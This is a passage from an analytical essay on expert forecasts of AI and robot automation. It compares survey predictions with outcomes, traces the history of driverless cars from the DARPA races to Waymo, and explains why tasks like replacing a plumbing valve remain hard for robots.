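The experts seem to have been too optimistic about physical tasks. In 2016 they gave dates of 2022 for laundry and 2024 for Lego, so those forecasts are at least four and two years too early. Each error will grow every year until a robot does the task. If the first robot that can assemble any Lego set arrives in 2060, the Lego forecast will have been slightly worse than the one about theorems.

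The Lego forecast may have been right. Few well-funded labs have any reason to build a robot for Lego, and one might manage it within a year if it tried. The evidence on laundry is stronger because several robotics companies have worked hard on it.

The 2016 forecasts looked very accurate at first. When Alexander graded them in 2023, six milestones had come later than the experts' median dates and six earlier, and AI had begun writing good high-school essays in exactly the year they expected. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% confidence intervals. Some had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, although the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

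Alexander suspects that respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. The forecasts for folding laundry fit this explanation well. The median answer moved from 2021.5 in 2016 to 2027 in 2022, so the predicted wait shrank by only half a year in six years. Over the same period, forecasts for the hardest mental tasks moved earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems and 14 years for writing a bestseller.

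Expectations shifted again after ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who were asked in which year each task would reach a set probability of being automated. The typical date for automating an AI researcher's job moved about 22 years earlier. The dates for writing a bestseller and for surgery each moved about six years earlier, but those for laundry, Lego and truck driving hardly changed. Compared with 2016, respondents in 2023 expected machines to take longer to replace truck drivers and surgeons and less time to replace AI researchers. Their forecasts were moving towards the order implied by Hinton's career advice, in which physical trades are automated last, though in 2023 they still expected machines to wire a house before they could prove theorems.

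The original order may be partly due to respondents judging tasks by how hard people find them. Their 2016 dates roughly follow the time people need to learn each task. A child can fold a shirt or build a Lego set, a truck driver trains for weeks, and surgeons and research mathematicians need a decade or more. According to Moravec's paradox, however, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

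The physical and mental tasks in the table also differ in difficulty, which makes them harder to compare. Many of the physical tasks are easy for people, while several of the mental ones are among the hardest things anyone does. Experts may have predicted automation too early for tasks that sound easy and too late for tasks that sound hard, whether or not the tasks were physical. Surgery would help separate the two explanations because it is both physical and difficult, but it is too early to score that forecast.

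Even leaving mathematics aside, the surveys were poor predictors of the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that respondents in 2022 expected AI to master soonest and the ones it had mastered by 2023, so their ranking was only slightly better than a random one.

### Why "every job" came 69 years after "every task"

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two groups' median dates were decades apart in all three surveys, a gap that might seem to measure the delay between mental and physical automation.

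| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, the two definitions should give almost the same date. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Both questions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

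Grace, Stewart and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that they don't know what causes the gap. One explanation they suggest is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If that explained the whole gap, the experts' estimate of the delay between automating mental and physical work would be about 70 years.

The forecasts for AI researchers help test whether physical work explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because their job involves almost no handwork. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, the automation of AI researchers 124 years away and the automation of all jobs (FAOL) 169 years away. A desk job therefore accounted for about 50 of the 95 years between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, all jobs 104 years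 away and AI researchers 109 years away. The last two answers are inconsistent, since "all jobs" includes AI researchers, but they mean that a desk job alone accounted for the entire gap. These regional groups were small, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, but in their answers physical work can explain at most about half of the gap.

The 2023 respondents also each named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Construction and repair were not in the top five. Some of the healthcare jobs involve skilled handwork, but respondents who named mathematicians or managers did not see robot dexterity as the obstacle to automation.

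The remaining explanation is the wording and order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then think of one that would be especially hard to automate. The HLMI group did neither. It was also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, an instruction missing from the FAOL question. Some people may also have answered the FAOL question about adoption, despite being told to think about feasibility. Changing the form of the HLMI question doubled the delay from 17 to 34 years, so several such differences together could plausibly have added decades.

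Very distant forecasts can widen the gap further. If a fifth of respondents think machines will never be able to do every job, the average probability among the others must reach 62.5% before the combined curve reaches 50%. The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

More recent forecasts don't isolate the effect of physical work either. AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for HLMI, using a definition limited to cognitive tasks. That is 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for all tasks, but the forecasters were different people and had seen just over a year more of progress. The 69-year gap shouldn't be used as an expert estimate of how far robots will lag behind software.

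### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers for new forecasts every month (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Some of the panel's forecasts about mathematics can already be scored. The median expert on the panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

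OpenAI's agents did it in September 2026. The 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and the 60% forecast has a score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Both forecasts concern much the same event, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence, but they err in the same direction as the AI Impacts surveys.

Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all the questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. This could mean that AI is harder to predict, or that Metaculus asks harder questions about it. The result also provides little evidence about forecasts for robots in particular. One of the site's most popular AI questions includes a robot test, assembling a Lego set,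 but it also requires the same AI to answer expert-level questions and pass programming interviews. Its date is therefore a forecast of when AI will pass the last of several tests, which may not be the physical one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a clearer forecast about driverless cars, though its outcome is not yet known. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expected 12%. To reach 20%, the share would have to roughly double every year for six years. Unlike the AI Impacts dates, this forecast is about adoption.

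The same experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. So they expected machines to take a fifth of the trips in one physical occupation while the number of desk workers was still rising. The two measures aren't equivalent, but people can evidently expect AI to master desk work before physical work without expecting desk workers to lose their jobs first.

The closest thing to a forecast for home robots comes from economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "moderate" progress, in which robots can navigate homes and do basic tasks, while AI writes high-quality novels and completes programming jobs that would take a person five days. The 47% applies to the whole scenario, so it isn't the economists' probability for home robots. They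 might expect the software but doubt the robots, or they might expect such robots in a faster scenario too. A robot that could do basic chores would still be far from meeting the AI Impacts test of wiring a new house without help.

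## Driving, a physical job forecast wrongly in both directions

Driving is the one physical occupation with a nearly complete forecasting record. In 2004 two leading economists thought computers could not drive in traffic. About a decade later, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars by around 2020. Both groups were wrong, for different reasons, and forecasters could easily make either mistake about plumbers.

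### The left turn

Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, ranked tasks by how easily a programmer could write rules for them. Arithmetic was at the easy end and pattern recognition at the hard end. Their example of pattern recognition was a truck driver processing a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. The two economists had helped devise the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks a year earlier, and they applied it to turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that the turn involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of ..." that would replicate what a driver does (quoted in *The Future of Employment*).

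The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert. The best one got a little over seven miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, the fastest at an average of about 19 miles an hour. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to a closed air force base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and several finished. Google hired some of the leading competitors. By October 2010 its eight cars had covered over 140,000 miles of public road with slight help from a person, and over 1,000 with none, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010). A trained operator always sat in the driver's seat.

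Software that learned from examples didn't need the full rules for a left turn, which Levy and Murnane had correctly predicted nobody would write down. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argues that economists had wrongly assumed a machine must follow the same rules as a person. A learning system can find different ones. In 2016 AlphaGo won a game of Go against a champion after playing a move that human experts had long considered awful. Even if a plumber can't explain how a good joint feels, that alone won't stop a machine from learning to make one.

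The 2004 forecast would still have been decent career advice. Someone who became a truck driver at 25 because of the book would have been 47 in 2026, when people still drove nearly all the trucks on American roads.

### Driverless by 2020

Google's success encouraged people to expect self-driving vehicles too soon. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars, according to *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020). A year later Frey and Osborne argued that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated".

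Many of the boldest deadlines for self-driving cars date from 2015 and 2016. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* cites a 2015 newspaper headline that told readers they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. In 2021, Gizmodo reviewed several forecasts that had failed and a few that had done better. The table combines some of these with forecasts from other sources.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
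|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun, Google, 2010 | Deployment is more than eight years away | After October 2018 | Correct |
| Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Partly: selected Arizona residents, with an employee at the wheel |
| Brad Templeton, consultant, 2013 | Robotaxis reach London | June 2026 | Nearly: three companies were waiting for regulators |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Chinese consumers can buy driverless cars | 2020 | No |
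| Business Insider, 2016 | Cars that handle every road situation without a driver | 2019 | No |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft trips are in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | No, almost none |
| Ford, 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles | 2021 | No |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Cars that need no driver within limited areas | 2022 | Correct |

Whether forecasters limited where the cars would go is a better guide to their accuracy than whether they had a commercial interest. McKinsey expected companies to start in particular areas, and warned that testing could take years because the cars had to encounter enough uncommon situations. Commercial interest could explain the failed forecasts from Lyft, Ford and Baidu, which all had investors to impress, but Thrun was leading Google's project when he gave the cautious estimate reported in Robohub's *Google self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless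 miles on California roads* (2010). Templeton (2026) says in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* that his exact date was a joke, though he based it on his real expectations at the time.

The optimists also trusted demonstrations too much. In one recent comparison, human drivers had about four crashes per million miles, or one every 250,000 miles. A perfect hour-long ride in 2015 was almost no evidence of whether the car could match that rate.

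The left turn remained difficult for years. *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) summarizes a Boston Globe story in which Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said in 2017 that he thought engineers would need five to ten more years to perfect it. The hard part was predicting what other drivers and pedestrians would do. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (Robohub, 2018) reports that neighbours of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, complained that its vans hesitated too long at a left turn near its office in Chandler, Arizona. Two years later, Waymo was offering the public driverless rides around Chandler.

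### Seventeen years to half a million rides a week

Google's first year of tests on public roads began in 2009, which gives the following lags.

| Stage | Date | Years since first tests |
|---|---|---|
| Google tests cars on California roads | 2009 | 0 |
| Waymo starts a paid service near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver | December 2018 | 9 |
| Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public there | October 2020 | 11 |
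| Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week | November 2026 | 17 |

The lag between the first test and driverless service depends on which test counts as the first. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that did 98% of its own steering while they worked the pedals. Driverless service began in 2020, 25 years after that trip and 13 years after DARPA's 2007 race.

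Waymo's driverless service grew very fast once it existed. Leonard and colleagues report that in early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5 to 10%, or between 50 and 200, had no backup driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives a figure of more than 500,000 driverless rides a week. The number therefore doubled about every six or seven months for almost seven years. Anyone who judged the technology by its use in 2020 would have badly underestimated it.

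Waymo still has a small share of the US ride-hailing market. Driverless cars had 0.27% of trips in late 2024, when Waymo gave roughly 150,000 rides a week. If the market has stayed the same size, half a million rides a week would be about 0.9%. Unlike the forecasts of 2016, the one by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is roughly on schedule. They expected 20% by the end of 2030, and steady growth towards that figure would have put the share at about 1.1% by now.

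### Trucks and drivers' jobs

Driverless trucks entered service first in places closed to the public. In 2008, trucks made by the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu were hauling ore commercially at a Chilean copper mine. Komatsu and its American rival Caterpillar have since deployed thousands, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). A mining company can keep other traffic off its roads and train everyone on site to stay clear of the trucks.

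The American company Aurora began hauling freight on public highways between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software kept driving. Commercial driverless trucks thus reached highways 17 years after they began working in a mine. This gap is a reason to be cautious about predicting progress in homes from progress in factories.

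Drivers have not lost their jobs in large numbers. Leonard and colleagues counted about 4.5 million American jobs driving taxis, buses, delivery vehicles and heavy trucks in 2018. The number of heavy-truck jobs grew from just under 2 million then to about 2.2 million in 2024. So far, demand for freight has affected that number far more than automation has.

Robotaxis barely affect the national total either. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides are the work of roughly 6,000 drivers, or 0.14% of the 4.5 million. The effect on ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix could be much larger, but many of them are self-employed and would lose fares before they lost a job.

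Truckers may also keep their jobs after software can do the steering. Karen Levy, who studies surveillance in trucking, expects people and machines to share the work in the medium term because truckers do both routine and safety-critical tasks, according to Phenomenal World (2022).

### What made driverless service possible

The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that Google's cars already had video cameras, radar, a laser range finder and maps made by human drivers. Better sensors helped later, but the cars had the basic equipment ten years before the public could ride without a driver.

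Detailed maps made automated driving much easier. A car can work out its position to within a few centimetres by comparing its sensor readings with the map, which also shows the lanes and junctions ahead. But a map can't show whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. For that, engineers needed software that could recognize people and vehicles and predict their movements. Machine learning greatly improved this software during the 2010s.

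Waymo also narrowed the task. It started in a sunny suburb with wide roads, and it still employs remote staff who can help when a car has trouble. "It is not autonomous driving," Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua, because people still do so much behind the scenes. By a strict definition of "unaided", the capability date for driving may not have arrived yet, though this hardly matters to taxi drivers, who compete with the cars for fares either way.

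### What slowed it down

Proving that a car is safe takes an enormous amount of driving, because serious crashes are rare. If human driving causes *r* deaths per mile, an equally dangerous car will cover *m* miles without a death with a probability of about *e*<sup>−*rm*</sup>. That probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*r*. Americans suffer about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. At Google's pace in 2010, that would have taken about 1,700 years.

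Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Sataua reports Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be of little use in judging today's cars.

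An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical of the comparison because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, although both analyses found one.

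On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite their good average safety record. Three had entered a construction closure near Burlingame the week before, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

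Freeways are in some ways easier for self-driving cars, since they have no left turns across traffic and few pedestrians. Leonard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that limited-access highways were more predictable, but that construction or debris could confuse the software. Six years later, engineers still hadn't fully solved this problem.

One bad crash can end a company's service. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A software fault can have wider consequences than an ordinary driver's mistake, which leads to one insurance claim, because the fault may be in every car in the fleet and the company is responsible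 for all of them.

Cost held the technology back too. Leonard and colleagues found that some models of how quickly people would adopt driverless cars underestimated the cars' cost by almost a factor of ten. They also cite a San Francisco case study in which automated taxis struggled to compete with owning a car, partly because of the cost of remote supervision. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour and watches one car, the company has saved little by removing the driver. If the supervisor can watch 20 cars, supervision costs $1.50 per car per hour. Better software therefore lowers costs even when the cars already drive well, because each one needs help less often.

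### Does the lag carry over to the trades?

Suppose a robot starts fixing pipes in customers' homes in 2028, while a plumber watches and only occasionally steps in. That would be roughly equivalent to Google's early road tests. If the trades followed the same schedule as driving, the public could hire the robot without a plumber in 2039, and robots would do about 1% of the work in 2045.

This schedule might also apply to plumbing because driving and plumbing share several obstacles. A plumber works in places that the robot's maker doesn't control, and old houses are full of rare problems. Even if a robot could handle 95% of valves, its failures on the rest would still flood many kitchens. Licensing rules and insurance would also slow adoption, and a company would probably start with the easiest jobs in a few cities.

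There are good reasons to expect a shorter lag, though. Google started working on self-driving cars before machine learning had transformed computer vision, whereas robot makers can already adapt large pretrained models. A plumbing robot can also stop and wait ten minutes while a remote worker decides what it should do next, whereas a car that stops on a freeway endangers the people behind it. Most plumbing mistakes cause leaks rather than deaths, so companies might not need hundreds of millions of trial jobs to show that their robots are safe enough.

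This advantage doesn't extend to all trade work. A badly fitted gas pipe can blow up a house, and faulty wiring can start a fire months after the electrician has left. Engineers usually learn of a car crash at once, but a robot might repeat a wiring mistake in a thousand homes before they discover it.

The main reason to expect a longer lag for trades such as plumbing than for driving is that they require contact with objects. A driver mostly has to avoid hitting things, while a plumber has to grip, twist and push them. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. They add that what robots learn in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for handling objects. Driverless cars also had a head start in hardware. Carmakers had spent a century refining the vehicle, and the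 software had only to steer, accelerate and brake, whereas nobody has yet built a robot hand with a comparable record in plumbing.

Mapping is also harder indoors. Waymo can use one map of a street for thousands of rides, but a plumbing company may visit a house once in five years and can't see the pipes inside the walls.

Safety testing will probably take less time for most repairs than it did for cars, but building a machine that can do the work will probably take longer. The eleven years between the first tests of self-driving cars and driverless service are therefore most useful for estimating how long robots will take to work alone once they can do real plumbing under supervision. No robot had reached that stage by late 2026, and the history of driving gives little indication of when one will.

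## Why skilled handwork is hard for robots

Plumbers routinely replace leaking valves under kitchen sinks, but by late 2026 no robot had shown that it could do this in an unfamiliar house. The plumber shuts off the water, loosens the nuts that hold the old valve, cleans the pipe, fits and tightens a new valve, and checks for drips. A robot could fail at any of these steps, mostly for reasons that also apply to other skilled handwork.

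### One leaking valve

The robot first has to see the valve, which may be at the back of a dark cupboard behind the waste pipe. Once it reaches in, its arm blocks the view from the cameras in its head. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one solution, a humanoid robot with extra cameras in its palms. In WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I.*, Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, suggested that software trained on plumbers' videos could go wrong just because it saw something "from a strange angle".

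Planning is probably the easiest stage for today's AI, because a language model can list the steps in the right order. Applying them is harder, because a robot reaching around a nut from behind has to reverse an instruction like "turn left to loosen". A language model can also check the robot's work as it goes. Anthropic found that newer models were better at recognizing when a robot's next move would fail, but their supervision still made results somewhat worse on tasks the robot's own control software could already do.

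The arm then has to get past the waste pipe, and a machine strong enough for the job may be too bulky for the cupboard. Rivière and Denain assessed a similar task, connecting cables inside a desktop computer's case, and found in February 2026 that no robot had attempted the whole task. Robots had succeeded with sockets that were easy to reach. One plugged in four types of connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds each time.

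To loosen a nut, a plumber grips the valve with one wrench and turns the nut with another, so that the pipe doesn't twist. Robots have done little work of this kind. In the closest thing to autonomous furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found, a robot positioned the planks and a person drove all the screws.

A plumber fitting a new nut has to tighten it enough to stop leaks but not so much that it damages the seal. The right force depends on the condition of the pipe, which a robot can't look up. The plumber can feel the resistance rise and stop, but a robot needs some way to measure how hard it is pushing, and many robots that learn from demonstrations don't have one.

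A plumber can feel tiny vibrations when a wrench starts to slide off a nut, and can tighten the grip before anything visibly moves. Touch sensors can detect these early signs of a slip, as well as sideways forces and small misalignments, according to *TacVLA* (2026). A camera shows the slip only once it has begun, and only if nothing blocks its view.

When a wrench slips, a robot may be able to put it back and try again, but it needs a different tool if the corners of the nut have worn round, and it has a different job to do if the old pipe has cracked. In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University proposes judging household robots by whether they can notice and correct their own mistakes, and by how long they can work before a person has to step in.

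### Why contact is difficult

When a robot touches something stiff, such as a pipe, a small position error produces a large force. If *k* is the combined stiffness of the arm and the pipe, an error of *x* produces a force *F* = *kx*. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, an arm that is 2 millimetres off pushes on the pipe with 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. A softer arm would push less hard, but it would struggle to loosen a tight nut.

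The threads on a valve are only a millimetre or two apart, and forcing the nut on at a slight tilt can ruin them. In 2025 Holson, who devised the Robot Olympics, estimated from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to within about 1 to 3 centimetres. Factory arms can repeat a motion to within a fraction of a millimetre, but that precision helps only if the robot has the valve's exact position.

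Engineers can solve a contact problem if they know both parts in advance. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Peg-in-Hole Isn't Kid Stuff* describes a spacecraft that docks with satellites by inserting a probe into the nozzle of their main engine. The institute and the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, spent several years assessing what could go wrong before the first successful mission, but no one can spend that long preparing to repair each customer's sink.

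Simulation could give robots inexpensive practice on thousands of sinks, and it works well for walking and backflips. Figure used only simulation to train the software that keeps its robot balanced. But Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that simulators are unreliable for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, and objects bend slightly where they touch. Both are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot can therefore master a task in simulation and still fail at it in a real kitchen.

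### Brooks's argument about touch

Several companies hope that humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people working. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that this would fail because video does not record touch.

Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image recognition and language by learning from huge collections of data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. For speech, they borrowed methods that telephone companies had developed to preserve the parts of a sound that listeners need. For images, they used networks modelled on the visual systems of animals. Engineers have no comparable methods for touch, because nobody has learned to record it, store it and play it back.

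People rely heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In one, she takes seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

The films also show that she could still do it. Someone who has already learned a skill with touch can apparently still perform it, slowly, with less touch. The same seems to be true of robots. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes *TacitTouch*, a method that trains a robot with only cameras to imitate one that also has touch sensors. On four simulated tasks involving a lot of contact, a robot trained and run on vision alone succeeded 61.5% of the time,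 and one with working touch sensors succeeded 79.5% of the time. The camera-only robot trained to imitate the touch-equipped one reached 77.5%. This supports Brooks's view that the training data should include touch, but suggests that the robot may not need many touch sensors on the job.

Robots that rely on cameras alone have also done better than experts expected. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, which Holson, who works with Brooks, had thought they would need. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that wrist cameras show the rubber fingers and the object deforming, and the software can infer the force from that.

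This is good evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, but it doesn't settle the matter. The robots learned from people operating them by remote control, not from videos of human hands. Rivière and Denain also found no sign that the robot could open other locks. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, as if it had learned those particular locks. Even with a sense of touch, the robot in *SimpleTouch* (2026) succeeded only 71.3% of the time on four real tasks after 50 demonstrations of each.

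Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, so both he and they have a financial stake in such predictions.

### The arithmetic of sixty-one steps

The robotics company Figure counted 61 actions in a four-minute demonstration of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The Decoder pointed out that the company gave no error rate, didn't say how many attempts the film had taken, and used plastic dishes. Replacing a valve could easily involve as many actions, so 61 is a useful number for working out how reliable a robot has to be.

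If a job has 61 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and the robot can't recover from them, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*<sup>61</sup>. That is about 54% when each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 94% at 99.9%, and about one job in 600 at 90%.

The ability to retry greatly improves these numbers. Suppose the robot always notices a failure, does no damage and can make two more attempts. A step that works 90% of the time then fails only if all three attempts fail, and the probability of that is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.001. The step now succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole job 94% of the time. A robot that recovers this well can fail a hundred times as often on first attempts as a robot that can't retry, and still finish as many jobs.

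Some failures are permanent, however. Let *c* be the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or does lasting damage, each step succeeds with probability

*s* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*).

The last column of the table assumes that the robot misses or can't undo one failure in ten, so *c* is 0.9.

| First-attempt success per step | Job success without retries | With two harmless retries per step | With unlimited retries, but one failure in ten permanent |
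|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 94% | 51% |
| 99% | 54% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Mistakes are easier to fix in laundry than in plumbing. A robot that folds a towel badly can shake it out and start again. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the French company Gobano Robotics says its robot folded towels for an 18-hour shift with a 99.5% success rate. The robot worked at 68% of a person's pace. The company calls the robot's ability to spot and correct mistakes a core part of the system. A plumbing robot can't undo a cracked pipe, and it may not detect a slow leak before it leaves.

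Real errors aren't independent either, since a corroded valve makes every step harder. Suppose the robot never fails a step in half of all houses and succeeds at each step 98% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the robot now finishes 65% of jobs without retries instead of 54%. Retries would help less than in the table, though, because the problem that caused the first failure is still there on the second attempt.

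### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the amount of data available to train language models and robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model.

A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. Some language models of 2024 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 240 words a minute reads about 320 tokens a minute. At that rate, reading all 15 trillion would take 47 billion minutes, or about 89,000 years without sleep.

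Robots need data that combine video with the commands sent to their motors. This data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task. The largest such collection that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which a team of people and robots had gathered in under a year. At that rate, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years. "Every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data," he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), where he also called the trades "very safe".

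To avoid that wait, Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages.

The 100,000-year figure is best read as a measure of scale rather than a forecast of a date. Companies can collect data faster by hiring more people, and nobody knows how many hours of handwork data are equivalent to an hour of reading. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because their task is more complex. But they might need less, since many of them start from a model that can already recognize a valve from its training on text and pictures.

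The gap also looks less daunting when measured in labour. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, or a year's work for about 440,000 people, which is roughly the number of plumbers and pipefitters in the United States. At $30 an hour, recording their work for a year would cost about $26 billion, less than some technology companies spend on data centres in a year.

### Learning from recordings of people

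That calculation assumes that recordings of people can substitute for data from robots. Goldberg doubts that ordinary internet video can do this. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover the exact motion of fingers from two-dimensional images. Companies are therefore paying people to wear cameras and sensors.

HUMXN, the company behind the free home repairs, works with plumbers and electricians in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami (HUMXN, 2026). Its recordings are meant to show what technicians examine, which tools they choose and how they know a repair has worked. Krishnaswamy had considered a similar scheme for plumbers and asked whether it would be easier to pay a plumber. It would be for one sink, but the scheme may be worthwhile for a company that can use the recordings to train thousands of robots.

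Recording people is a quick way to collect training data for robots. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people gave 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands, compared with 135 when operating a robot. Two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data produced better results than three hours of robot data. In another project, the robot performed worse when the proportion of human data was too high, so some robot data still seems necessary.

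So far, more recordings of people have kept improving results. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with every increase in human data up to 7,831 hours. But each further gain of the same size appears to require a larger increase in data. *EgoScale* (2026) found that between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, errors in predicting people's hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled.

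The largest test used up to 50 times as much data. *ZEGO* (2026) reports that the developers of the Dyna-2 model increased its human training video from 1,000 to 1 million hours and kept the later robot training fixed. Average performance on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53%, or about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, closing Goldberg's whole data gap would raise performance to about 85%. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, and better training methods could easily beat it, but it suggests that more video alone won't make a robot reliable at plumbing. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that variety matters as well as quantity, so a thousand hours of video from different houses should help more than a thousand hours at one sink.

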